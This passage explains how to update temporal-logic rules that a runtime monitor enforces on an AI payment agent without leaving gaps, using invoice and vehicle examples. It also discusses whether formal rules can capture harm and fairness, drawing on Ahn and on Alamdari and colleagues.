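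A new rule can also contradict an obligation that is still open. If the company puts the supplier on the blocked list with nine days left to pay, the agent must satisfy ◇≤9 *paid* ∧ □¬*paid*, which is impossible. Before the change takes effect, a program should combine the new rule with every remaining formula and check that some run can satisfy the result. If none can, a person has to decide which obligation to cancel.

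Invoices that the monitor has stopped checking need attention too. Suppose the officer approved a $14,200 invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the company starts requiring two approvals. The remaining formula for this invoice is already "true", so the monitor will let the agent pay on Wednesday with one approval. To prevent this, staff must find every approved but unpaid invoice and apply the new rule to it.

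Some rules depend on earlier events. To stop split invoices, the company might add a rule on Wednesday that forbids paying one supplier more than $10,000 in any seven days without approval. If the agent paid a supplier $7,100 on Tuesday and pays the same supplier another $7,100 on Thursday, a monitor that started from zero on Wednesday will count only the second payment. The monitor has to load the previous week's payments from the log before it starts enforcing the rule.

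Changing a moving machine's specification at the wrong moment can make a violation inevitable. A vehicle that is travelling at 20 m/s and needs 40 m to stop is still safe 42 m from a wall. If its operator then requires it to stay at least 5 m from the wall, it needs 45 m and can no longer comply. The enforcement program should therefore keep the old rule until the vehicle reaches a state from which it can meet the new one.

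### Whether rules can capture harm

Amending the specification will not help if no formula can express what the company cares about. Critics argue that this is true of social concepts such as harm and fairness. Even someone who could predict every consequence of a payment would still have to decide which consequences count as harm, so a better world model would not resolve their objection.

Ahn argues that justice cannot be reduced to a single mathematical objective. The classic definition, "giving each person what is due", does not specify whether need, contribution, ability or legal right determines what is due. Suppose the company can afford to pay only one of two $8,000 invoices this week. One is older, and the other comes from a supplier that cannot pay its staff. A formula can give priority to either invoice, but someone must first decide which should have it.

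Numerical tests can also miss injustice. In one of Ahn's examples, a hiring system recommends applicants from every group at the same rate but gives them no way to correct its mistakes. In another, a school gives fewer resources to pupils who a model predicts will do badly, and their poor results then confirm the prediction, so a monitor that checked only the model's error rate would detect no problem.

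However, a rule can prevent some harm without defining it. Ahn's own proposal forbids an agent to take actions with outside consequences unless those actions fall within boundaries that people have authorised in advance. The transfer rule also stops some frauds without a formula for fraud. Alamdari and colleagues recommend formal logic only where a requirement needs a precise meaning. They also cite the view that auditors need explicit criteria they can verify, because a general assessment of whether a system is "fair" or "safe" is too vague.

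Many requirements contain both kinds of condition. In one of Alamdari and colleagues' examples, a customer-service agent must greet each customer warmly and give its identification number before saying anything else. A program can check the number exactly, but the warmth of the greeting is a matter of judgement. The company can enforce the identification requirement automatically and have people review samples of the greetings for warmth.

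This reply justifies enforcing narrow rules, but people still have to use social judgement to set the boundaries. A limit of $2,000 would stop more fraud than one of $10,000 but also delay more small suppliers, and logic cannot determine which matters more. Narrow rules also do harm if managers read "satisfied" as "safe". A dashboard that shows "no transfer above $10,000 without a recorded approval" is less likely to mislead them than a green light.
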